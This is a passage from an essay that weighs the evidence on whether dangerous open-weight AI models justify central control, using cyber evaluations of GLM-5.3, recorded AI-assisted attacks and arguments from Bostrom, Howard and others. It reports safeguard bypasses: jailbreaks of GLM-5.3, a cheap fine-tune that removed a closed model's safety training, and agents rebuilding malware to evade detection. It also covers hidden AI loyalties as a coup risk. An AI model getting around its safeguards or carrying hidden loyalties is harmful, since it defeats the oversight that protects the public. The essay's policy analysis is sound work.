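Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while it worked on the safeguards, a staged release that Tse and colleagues later described as careful. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights in late August, a few days before its own deadline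 according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Two weeks is enough time to learn more about a model, partly because outside partners with early access can supply evidence that a developer alone can't, but it is too short to repair much of the world's software. Better safeguards were also of limited use once the model's weights were public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after that point.

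Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September. They concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that its release significantly increased what malicious people could do. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on the protected Claude models. The finding about capability matters more, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. By one count from the report, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had the same number of attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

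Anthropic has a commercial interest, so it matters that others found much the same. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that put the model's ability to build attacks at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

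The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's long attacks. Closed models still did better. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten scenarios, so its average success rate was at most 23%, whereas Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on the same framework.

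Tests built on public code may exaggerate how well a model finds new flaws. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice a change without understanding why it's dangerous. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the result doesn't show that open models are worse.

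*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that alarm about the release might exceed the threat, since Kimi K3 had never managed to run its own code on a target in the joint evaluation. This argument was weak because Kimi K3 had scored only 32%, compared with 54% for the released model.

Nathan Lambert made a better argument. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it, and that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This was some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time to judge by.

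I find the timing most telling. In July AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the leap that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching that leap less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is a good example both for the claim that restricted release only delays the spread of a dangerous skill and for the claim that it gains several months.

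### Attacks with closed models

The most detailed record of real attacks concerns closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI in almost every part of its work, from choosing victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its malware, its AI agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. In one intrusion the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

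Anthropic also disrupted criminals it suspects belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters. They stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another case, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. After they broke into a software company, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

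These cases are strong evidence that AI helps real attackers work faster and against more victims. It is harder to say how much it helps, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison, and Anthropic selected its most notable cases. Similar spies and extortionists also succeeded before they had language models.

Every one of these attackers used a closed service, so these cases are not evidence that open weights are dangerous. If anything, they weaken one argument for centralised control, that companies can keep dangerous abilities from criminals by hosting the models. Anthropic did eventually notice the attackers and shut them out, which Z.ai couldn't have done with downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, but by then the attackers had already robbed many victims. Some of them used access keys stolen from other customers, in one case for about three weeks.

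There is still an indirect connection. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, so people can now download a model roughly comparable to some that these attackers could use. An attacker who switches to such a model loses little ability and no longer has to worry about being monitored.

### Attacks with open models

When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it let hackers work in private. Companies could log everything hackers did with closed models, and Saxe thought the risk of exposure had held many of them back. Saxe predicted an underground trade in access to open models and serious automated attacks before the end of the year.

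The early evidence showed only interest in using open models for hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. In August Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This finding doesn't by itself show that the attackers used open weights, because an agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

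Stronger evidence came in November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

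The British report bears directly on openness because it lists open models among the attackers' tools, and it makes Lambert's point from early October look dated. But it also lists resold access, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without open weights. The rise may not be due to GLM-5.3, whose weights came out just before September. Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, agents were improving all the time, and criminals may have needed the summer to learn how to use the tools they already had.

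The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. That suggests better defence could prevent much of the harm, but hospitals and small companies have had good advice about passwords and updates for decades and often haven't followed it. The FBI's warning concerns AI-enabled attacks in general, so it is evidence that the danger is real but not that open models are responsible.

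Comparing reported attacks probably overstates how dangerous closed models are relative to open ones, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic has logs of attacks on its own service, but investigators have to infer the use of a private copy of an open model from what the attacker leaves behind.

### What defenders gain

Hacking skills are also useful for defence, and defenders have used them on a large scale. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

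The two numbers support different policies. The Glasswing figure is evidence for restricted release, because the defenders found those flaws while attackers had no comparable model. Most of Z.ai's figure dates from before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, so it shows what the developer could do with its own model rather than what strangers did with a downloaded one. The clearest defensive case for open weights is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. This is only one example, but it's of a kind that nobody writing an access policy would have anticipated.

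Defenders who find a flaw must also repair it and get users to install the update. Suppose defenders get first access to a model that can find 100 flaws in a widely used program. They repair 90 of them, but 30% of users never install the update. Those users still have all 100 flaws and the rest have 10, so the average is now 37 per user. Repairing 90% of the flaws has removed only 63% of the exposure. Even that figure overstates the protection, since an attacker may need only one flaw, and a published repair can show attackers what to look for on machines that haven't been updated.

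Saxe wrote in June that defenders had used the best models to fix flaws far faster than attackers had exploited new ones, and that governments and companies should concentrate on getting AI to defenders, even if some attackers get it too. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is trying this in its own departments. Saxe may have been right about the spring, when few attackers had a comparable model, but his claim needs new evidence after GLM-5.3 and the rise in attacks that autumn.

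I don't think anyone has shown whether open models help defenders or attackers more. The counts of flaws are large and the reports of attacks are worrying, but they don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented or how many there would have been if defenders had no AI. To find out which side gains more, somebody would have to follow a set of organisations over time and record which had AI-assisted defences, how quickly they repaired known flaws and how often attackers got in.

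### Which burdens the evidence meets

Several of the claims behind "this model is too dangerous to release" are factual, and tests, trials and attacks can provide evidence about them. I would summarise that evidence for the strongest open models of late 2026 as follows.

| Claim | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do serious damage or help people do it | Well supported, at least against weakly defended targets | Supported for written plans, unresolved for laboratory work |
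| Some people have the will and the other means | Well supported by recorded attacks | Attempts at misuse occur, but few people have the other means |
| Publishing the weights adds to what attackers have | Supported for GLM-5.3 when it came out; weaker for later models of similar ability | Not shown |
| Defenders would not prevent most of the added harm | Not shown, and neither is the opposite | These trials did not test it |

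On hacking, critics of open release have presented enough evidence to require an answer. A developer who wants to publish a model clearly better than those already available can't dismiss the danger as hypothetical, and should at least have independent test results. But the critics have not shown that withholding such a model would prevent most attacks, because criminals have used closed models very successfully. Supporters who say that openness favours defence also bear a burden of proof, and counts of discovered flaws don't meet it.

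In biology the answer depends much more on the standard of proof. If restriction requires evidence that a model probably makes an attack much easier, the laboratory trial is evidence against it. If a small chance is enough, the trial offers no reassurance, because its result is compatible with a model nearly tripling novices' success rate. Larger trials could reduce this uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need roughly 700 participants, more than four times as many as in the largest study so far. They would also need to finish before the models they were testing became outdated.

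## What the case for central control must show besides danger

Suppose larger trials established that the next open-weight model would help many novices make a dangerous virus. Governments would then have a strong reason to act, but they would still need four more premises to conclude that only a few companies or governments should have such models.

### The argument in full

1. If most people can get the most capable models, some of them will cause serious harm.
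2. Limiting those models to a few companies or governments would prevent much of that harm.
3. No milder measure would prevent enough of it.
4. We can trust the people in control, or others can check them.
5. Central control would do less harm than it prevents.

Therefore, a few companies or governments should control the most capable models.

However strong the evidence that a model is dangerous, it does not by itself justify central control. Even when everyone agrees that a model would help criminals rob banks, control could be pointless because a foreign company is about to publish an equally good one. It could be unnecessary because the banks can repair their systems within a month, or reckless because the agency in charge would use the model to read its opponents' messages. It could also do more damage than the robberies if hospitals and small companies lost the tool that protected them.

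The error-cost threshold, C / (e × D), accounts for how effective control is and how much harm it does. But it compares control only with doing nothing, so a restriction can pass the test even when a less harmful measure would be better.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest general case for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

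Bostrom thinks our world could not cope with such a discovery, for three reasons. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to make all states cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would use the weapon even if it ruined them too. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless these conditions change a great deal. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

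Some invented numbers show why the number of people with access matters so much. If 100 million people have a dangerous model and one in ten million would attack with it, there are ten attackers. If each has a 1% chance of success per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10% a year. If only 10,000 people with the same mix of motives have the model, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. Even a fairly untrustworthy controller might pose less than a 10% annual risk. But the argument depends heavily on the attackers' chance of success. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance, the annual risk would be only 0.1%, and a 0.1% annual risk that the controllers cause an equal disaster would cancel the benefit.

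Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional and doesn't establish that any AI model is a black ball. It also calls for far more control than most people in this dispute propose. If one person with a copy can destroy a city, somebody has to watch everyone, everywhere, which goes well beyond three companies keeping their weights private. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant stay in power. His argument therefore makes premises 2 and 4 harder to prove, because the control has to be nearly complete and the people who run it would be correspondingly powerful.

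### Seger and colleagues on doing without open weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues make a more practical case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agree that open-source software has done far more good than harm, but they expect the balance to be worse for very capable AI models, partly because flaws in a model take a long time to investigate and are rarely simple to fix. They conclude that some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", and may become safe to publish later as society becomes more resilient.

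Their most useful contribution is to ask what people want from openness and whether they could get it another way. Outside experts who want to find flaws could have special access for research and audits. Scientists who want faster progress could work together in secure facilities. People who want a say in how AI develops could have democratic oversight of the companies' decisions. If these substitutes work, withholding weights deprives people of much less than supporters of open models fear, so C falls.

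Seger and colleagues admit that the substitutes have shortcomings, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows two of them. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that after closed models refused the job, Hugging Face ran an open model on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days. A scheme for vetted defenders could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined beforehand, but the company would still have had to send sensitive data to somebody else.

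Oversight is an even less complete substitute. If the overseers fail, people who hold a model's weights can keep using them, while people with only a vote must wait and hope to win it. This may be why Seger, by 2026, was calling the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

The paper recommends that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, perhaps through liability, licences or fines, but says that somebody must first study what each would cost and whether it would be legal. This recommendation falls far short of proving premises 3 to 5.

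### Howard's dilemma

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is still the sharpest attack on licensing. It answers a white paper with what amounts to a dilemma. The white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced by a regulator or through licences.

1. AI will either stop short of overwhelming power or become the most powerful technology in history.
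2. If it stops short, licensing is needless, because ordinary law can punish people who misuse AI.
3. If it becomes that powerful, whoever has the full model will have far more power than people who can use only a restricted service.
4. Licensing would leave full models with a few large companies, and with anyone ruthless enough to steal them.
5. Historically, such large differences in power have led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.
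6. So licensing is either needless or disastrous.

The first horn is weak because it leaves out most of the possibilities. An AI model could be good enough to help a small gang shut down a hospital network but not good enough to let its owner rule a country. The open models of late 2026 are roughly in that range. Ordinary law also does little about attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach. Howard thought there was time to wait, and cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That estimate is less reassuring after several years in which forecasters underestimated AI progress.

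The second horn is stronger, but it assumes that publishing the weights would spread the power. One can reply that weights are of little use without computers. Webster notes that the best open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, and only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the necessary chips. If a company with a million chips and a university with a hundred both have the same model, the company can run ten thousand times as many copies. In a world where AI does most of the work, that gap might concentrate power nearly as much as a monopoly would.

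This reply only partly succeeds. Hugging Face is not one of the largest AI companies, but it had enough hardware to make good use of an open model. Running a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper very quickly. The price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, though Gomes points out that training new models remains expensive and concentrated. Open weights therefore spread power from a handful of organisations to perhaps thousands, which is far from everyone but may be enough to keep the handful in check.

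Howard's essay argues both that licensing would concentrate AI in a few hands and that control is hopeless, because weights are easy to copy and gamers could pool their computers to train new models. These claims are in tension, since power won't stay concentrated if control fails that badly. Howard answers that leaks favour the rich and the unscrupulous, so companies, governments and organised criminals get the models while law-abiding people go without. This is plausible if a few copies leak privately, but less so if the weights end up on a public website where anyone can get them.

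Bostrom's argument applies to the second horn as well. Howard trusts broad access because most people are not criminals and would use AI to protect one another. But if a technology is immensely powerful, safety depends on the many stopping the few in time, and their numbers alone don't guarantee that. Howard and Bostrom imagine the same kind of AI but fear different holders of it. The dilemma shows that anyone proposing a licensing scheme for extremely powerful AI must explain how it would restrain the licence-holders and the licensing board, which Howard thinks might itself become the most powerful group in the world. It doesn't show that restraining them is impossible.

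### Would restriction prevent the harm?

The campaign in Washington against Chinese open-weight models is a good test of premise 2. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials considered several measures in 2025, including trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared slowing innovation stopped them all. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026, but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for copying American models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

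In November two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That week the administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose that they use Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

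| Measure | Who would have to act differently | Would it keep weights from attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese developers on the Entity List | American companies that deal with them | No; Zhipu was already listed when it published GLM-5.3 |
| Make American hosts liable for breaches | Cloud companies | Hardly; attackers can run the model elsewhere |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and operators | No |
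| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | American businesses | No |
| Require licences for data centres that rent advanced computing to Chinese companies (in force since 19 November) | Data centres and chip suppliers | Perhaps, by slowing later models |

Almost all these measures restrict law-abiding Americans, so evidence that GLM-5.3 helps hackers does little to support them. The committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule about federal contracts would not have protected those banks. The measures may be sensible for other reasons. The committees also worry about hidden flaws, the alleged theft of American technology and dependence on a rival state, and they recall that Congress had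 to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telephone equipment.

The committees also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. They warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, but the same would be true of an equally capable American model. Their report is therefore an argument about whose open models Americans should use, and it gives little support for restricting such models to a small group.

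Controls on chips act earlier, before there is a model to publish. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. But CSIS (2025), the Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek apparently trained a leading open model in 2024 on chips bought before the controls began. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about eight months, according to Gomes. The November rule is meant to close two gaps, rented computing and resale through third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The most likely result is delay, which prevents harm only if defenders use the extra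 time.

A restriction on American models can also lead users to switch to foreign ones. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, and Anthropic, unable to check nationalities, switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order did not cause the release, but customers did have an alternative. However, GLM-5.2 was much less capable at hacking than Anthropic's best models, so an attacker who had to switch would have lost considerable capability.

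Gomes argues more generally that bans drive people away from services that can be audited and towards ones that can't. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade bans, but an office worker who secretly uses a chatbot is poor evidence of what a terrorist would do. A stronger argument is that the safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. In 2024 researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it through the company's own service, with ten examples and less than $0.20. A company can refuse such jobs, but keeping a model closed should not count as 100% effective.

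### China's choice

China's government is best placed to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster has no doubt that it could, and infers that it didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and they undercut the prices of American rivals. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change Beijing's mind, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise.

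According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves. The draft exempts technology that is already public and use through apps and online services, and it promises simplified licences for open-source exports. China would thus regulate transfers of the technology but not hosted access, which the American order in June restricted.

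*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the government was still consulting on the draft rules. The rules allow open releases for now, but registration gives officials an opportunity to refuse them.

Supporters of open models often argue that restriction is futile because China will publish its models anyway. That prediction needs evidence like any other. It was a good one in 2026, but it would be weaker if China suffered a serious attack or reached an agreement with the United States. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, but advocates of control can't assume an agreement that doesn't exist. The evidence so far supports a weak form of premise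 2, that restriction can delay attackers' access to a dangerous ability by some months, but not the stronger claim that a few companies or governments could keep that ability to themselves for years.

### Milder measures

An attacker needs more than a model, so governments can often act on the other things an attack requires. Howard suggests securing laboratories and equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. Making all those printers safe would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than policing the world's computers. Howard adds that an AI that can find a weak point for an attacker can also find it for a defender. That is fair, but the defender still has to repair it.

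Many companies that make DNA to order already check orders against known dangerous sequences, but this screening has gaps. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and that updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions. Screening must also be nearly universal, because a single careless supplier could fill a dangerous order. Restrictions on model weights have the same kind of weakness, though there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who could copy a file.

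For hacking, the main milder alternative to central control is fixing software flaws faster. AI has made flaws easier to find than to fix. According to Uren's newsletter, the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, most likely found with AI. A government might prevent more attacks by spending money on software maintainers and hospital computers than by spending the same amount on a licensing agency, but nobody has tested this.

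Liability works best on people who can be identified and can pay. It could make cloud companies and businesses that adapt open models more careful, and Gomes notes that revised European law already makes some of them liable for defective products. It won't deter an anonymous criminal, and it is weak against catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion publishes a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is only $20 million. Liability therefore gives it about 2% of the financial incentive to prevent the damage that it would have if it could pay in full.

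No single measure replaces control of the weights, but several together might come close. In the earlier case, restriction costs 20, prevents 80% of a harm of 1,000, and is worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of danger. Suppose that screening, repairs and liability would together prevent 70% of the harm at a cost of 5. At a 10% chance of danger, control gains 80 − 20 = 60, while the milder package gains 70 − 5 = 65. Control is the better choice only if the chance of danger is above 15%, six times the original threshold. Advocates of control therefore have to compare their proposal with the best plausible alternative, not only with inaction.

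This comparison favours control in some cases. If a model could help novices cause a pandemic and neither screening nor vaccines would stop most of the deaths, the milder package might prevent only 10% of the harm. Advocates would then have a strong argument for premise 3, which they could support with evidence about laboratories and vaccines.

### Trusting or checking those in control

Seizing power has usually required the help of many people, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader would no longer need those people if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts.

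"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Somebody could secretly build in a loyalty that outsiders can't detect and that passes to later systems. And a small group could have exclusive use of abilities that matter in a coup, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning. Central control doesn't necessarily cause the first two, but it creates the third by design. The paper's suggested remedies include clear rules on whom AI systems may obey, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent institutions to the same abilities. None of these requires publishing a model's weights, since a legislature, a court and an opposition party could each have access to a strong model that the public can't download.

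Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also compares one central project with several, where AGI means AI that can do most human intellectual work. A single project might reduce reckless competition between American companies, but it might also alarm China and speed up international competition. It could be easier to guard, though it would be a more tempting target. It would almost certainly concentrate power. The paper leans against a single project but treats the balance as uncertain.

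Whether one project is safer than several depends on how often rival projects could stop one another from seizing power. If a single project has a 1% chance each year of trying to seize power and nobody could stop it, the chance that it does so within 20 years is about 18%. With three projects, each with the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one tries is about 45%, but if the other two can stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful seizure is about 6%. In this example, three projects are safer than one only if they can stop more than two-thirds of one another's attempts. They are less likely to manage that if one is far ahead of the others or if all three answer to the same president.

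We can't yet learn much from companies' records about how they would use exclusive power, but there is some evidence that they may want it. A source whom Axios describes as close to the administration claimed that leading laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused the closed laboratories of trying to eliminate their competition. These accusations justify scrutiny but prove little, because the source is anonymous, Sacks has long campaigned on this issue, and Dario Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban.

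Advocates can support premise 4 better by describing institutional checks than by vouching for the controllers' character. They could specify who may read the logs of what the controllers ask their models to do, which court could order them to stop, and how a legislature could end the arrangement if the executive wanted to keep it. Advocates should also acknowledge that each additional inspector or institution with access is another possible source of a leak, so some safeguards against tyranny make control less effective at preventing misuse.

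### Holding both dangers to one standard

Fears of concentrated power and of engineered pandemics rest on similar kinds of evidence. Yet people who worry about misuse sometimes dismiss concentrated power as speculation, and their opponents do the same with engineered pandemics.

| Evidence | Misuse of widely available models | Abuse of central control |
|---|---|---|
| History without AI | Crime and terrorism are common | Coups, secret police and abusive monopolies are common |
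| How AI could make it worse | Gives a few people skills that used to need a team | Replaces people who might refuse orders |
| Present conditions | Open models can attack weakly defended networks | A few companies have the strongest models, and two countries have most of the computing power |
| Recorded cases with AI | Many cyberattacks, some with open models | No seizure of power; one government order led to the loss of two models worldwide |
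| The feared catastrophe | Has not happened | Has not happened |

The June order shows how much one official decision can do when everyone depends on the same provider. The government gave a security reason for the order, so it isn't proof of abuse.

The misuse of AI for hacking is clearly less hypothetical than an AI-enabled coup, because it already has victims. Its misuse for biological weapons is about as hypothetical as a coup. The direct evidence of that danger consists of tests and trials, and nobody has run a comparable trial of how a company or government behaves with exclusive control of powerful AI. There are more historical examples of rulers who abused power than of private groups that killed thousands with a disease, but no example of either involves AI like today's.

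People should apply the same standard to the dangers of powerful AI and the dangers of controlling it centrally. Someone who would restrict a model because of a 2.5% chance of a pandemic must take seriously a 2.5% chance that the restriction leads to a lasting dictatorship. Likewise, someone who refuses to restrict anything until a catastrophe has been documented can't consistently oppose a licensing agency on the grounds that it might become tyrannical in twenty years. A fair look at the evidence may still produce different estimates for the two dangers, in which case the larger one should count for more.

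Premise 5 also includes harms much less dramatic than dictatorship. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*), and many companies that use such models chose them because they are cheap. Countries without the chips to train a model can adapt a smaller open one to their own languages and laws. If open releases stopped, these countries would have to rely on foreign services or ageing models. Because these losses are nearly certain and both catastrophes are only possible, the losses should count at close to full value.

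How much advocates have to prove depends on how much control they want. A developer that withholds one model for three months while defenders repair their systems needs decent evidence of danger and a realistic plan for the repairs. It needs very little proof that it can be trusted to govern, because it would not be governing anyone. The case for a permanent licensing authority that decides who may build the most capable models needs all five premises. As of late 2026, its advocates have good evidence for the first premise only in hacking, partial evidence for the second, and mostly proposals for the other three.

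## Evidence that only one side can see

Advocates of central control sometimes say they have better evidence than they can publish. They may well be right. Developers test models that nobody else has, and governments learn about attacks from classified sources. If a researcher proves that a model is dangerous by publishing a way around its safeguards, attackers can use the same method.

People with private evidence can choose which parts of it to mention. A developer may play down a danger to protect a product launch, or exaggerate it to make the product sound powerful. Officials may exaggerate it to justify an order they wanted to give anyway. Outsiders who hear only the conclusion can't tell whether a warning is honest.

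### Whom private evidence can convince

Whether private evidence can meet a burden of proof depends on who has to be convinced. A developer can convince a regulator by showing it test results in confidence. People who haven't seen the results may still accept the regulator's decision, just as newspaper readers accept a verdict without seeing all the evidence. But readers trust the jury because it doesn't work for the prosecution and because the defendant had a chance to answer. If the same officials hold the evidence, judge it and issue the order, nobody independent of them has been convinced.

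American courts have developed rules for such cases. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that before the government labels an organisation a security risk, it must normally notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the organisation reply in writing. It can skip these steps if it shows a particular need to act quickly, for example because a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it.

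The court applied this rule in Anthropic's favour on 27 August 2026, in a dispute separate from the June order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them, and the government no longer claims otherwise. The judge found that Anthropic could easily have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had told it their reasons first. Secrecy did not justify withholding those reasons, since the government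 later filed its whole record publicly.

Other judges might require less evidence. In a related case about the same label, two of three appeal judges questioned whether a court could second-guess the Pentagon, and suggested that it might be reason enough that AI is unpredictable and the supplier isn't trusted. The third called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the label because it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than judicial interference with military supplies during a war (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). This reasoning compares the harm that each possible error would do, and it gives weak evidence much more weight whenever the government mentions a war.

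### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model's hacking skills. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and that nobody objected.

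Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also said that the hacking skills of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

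Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

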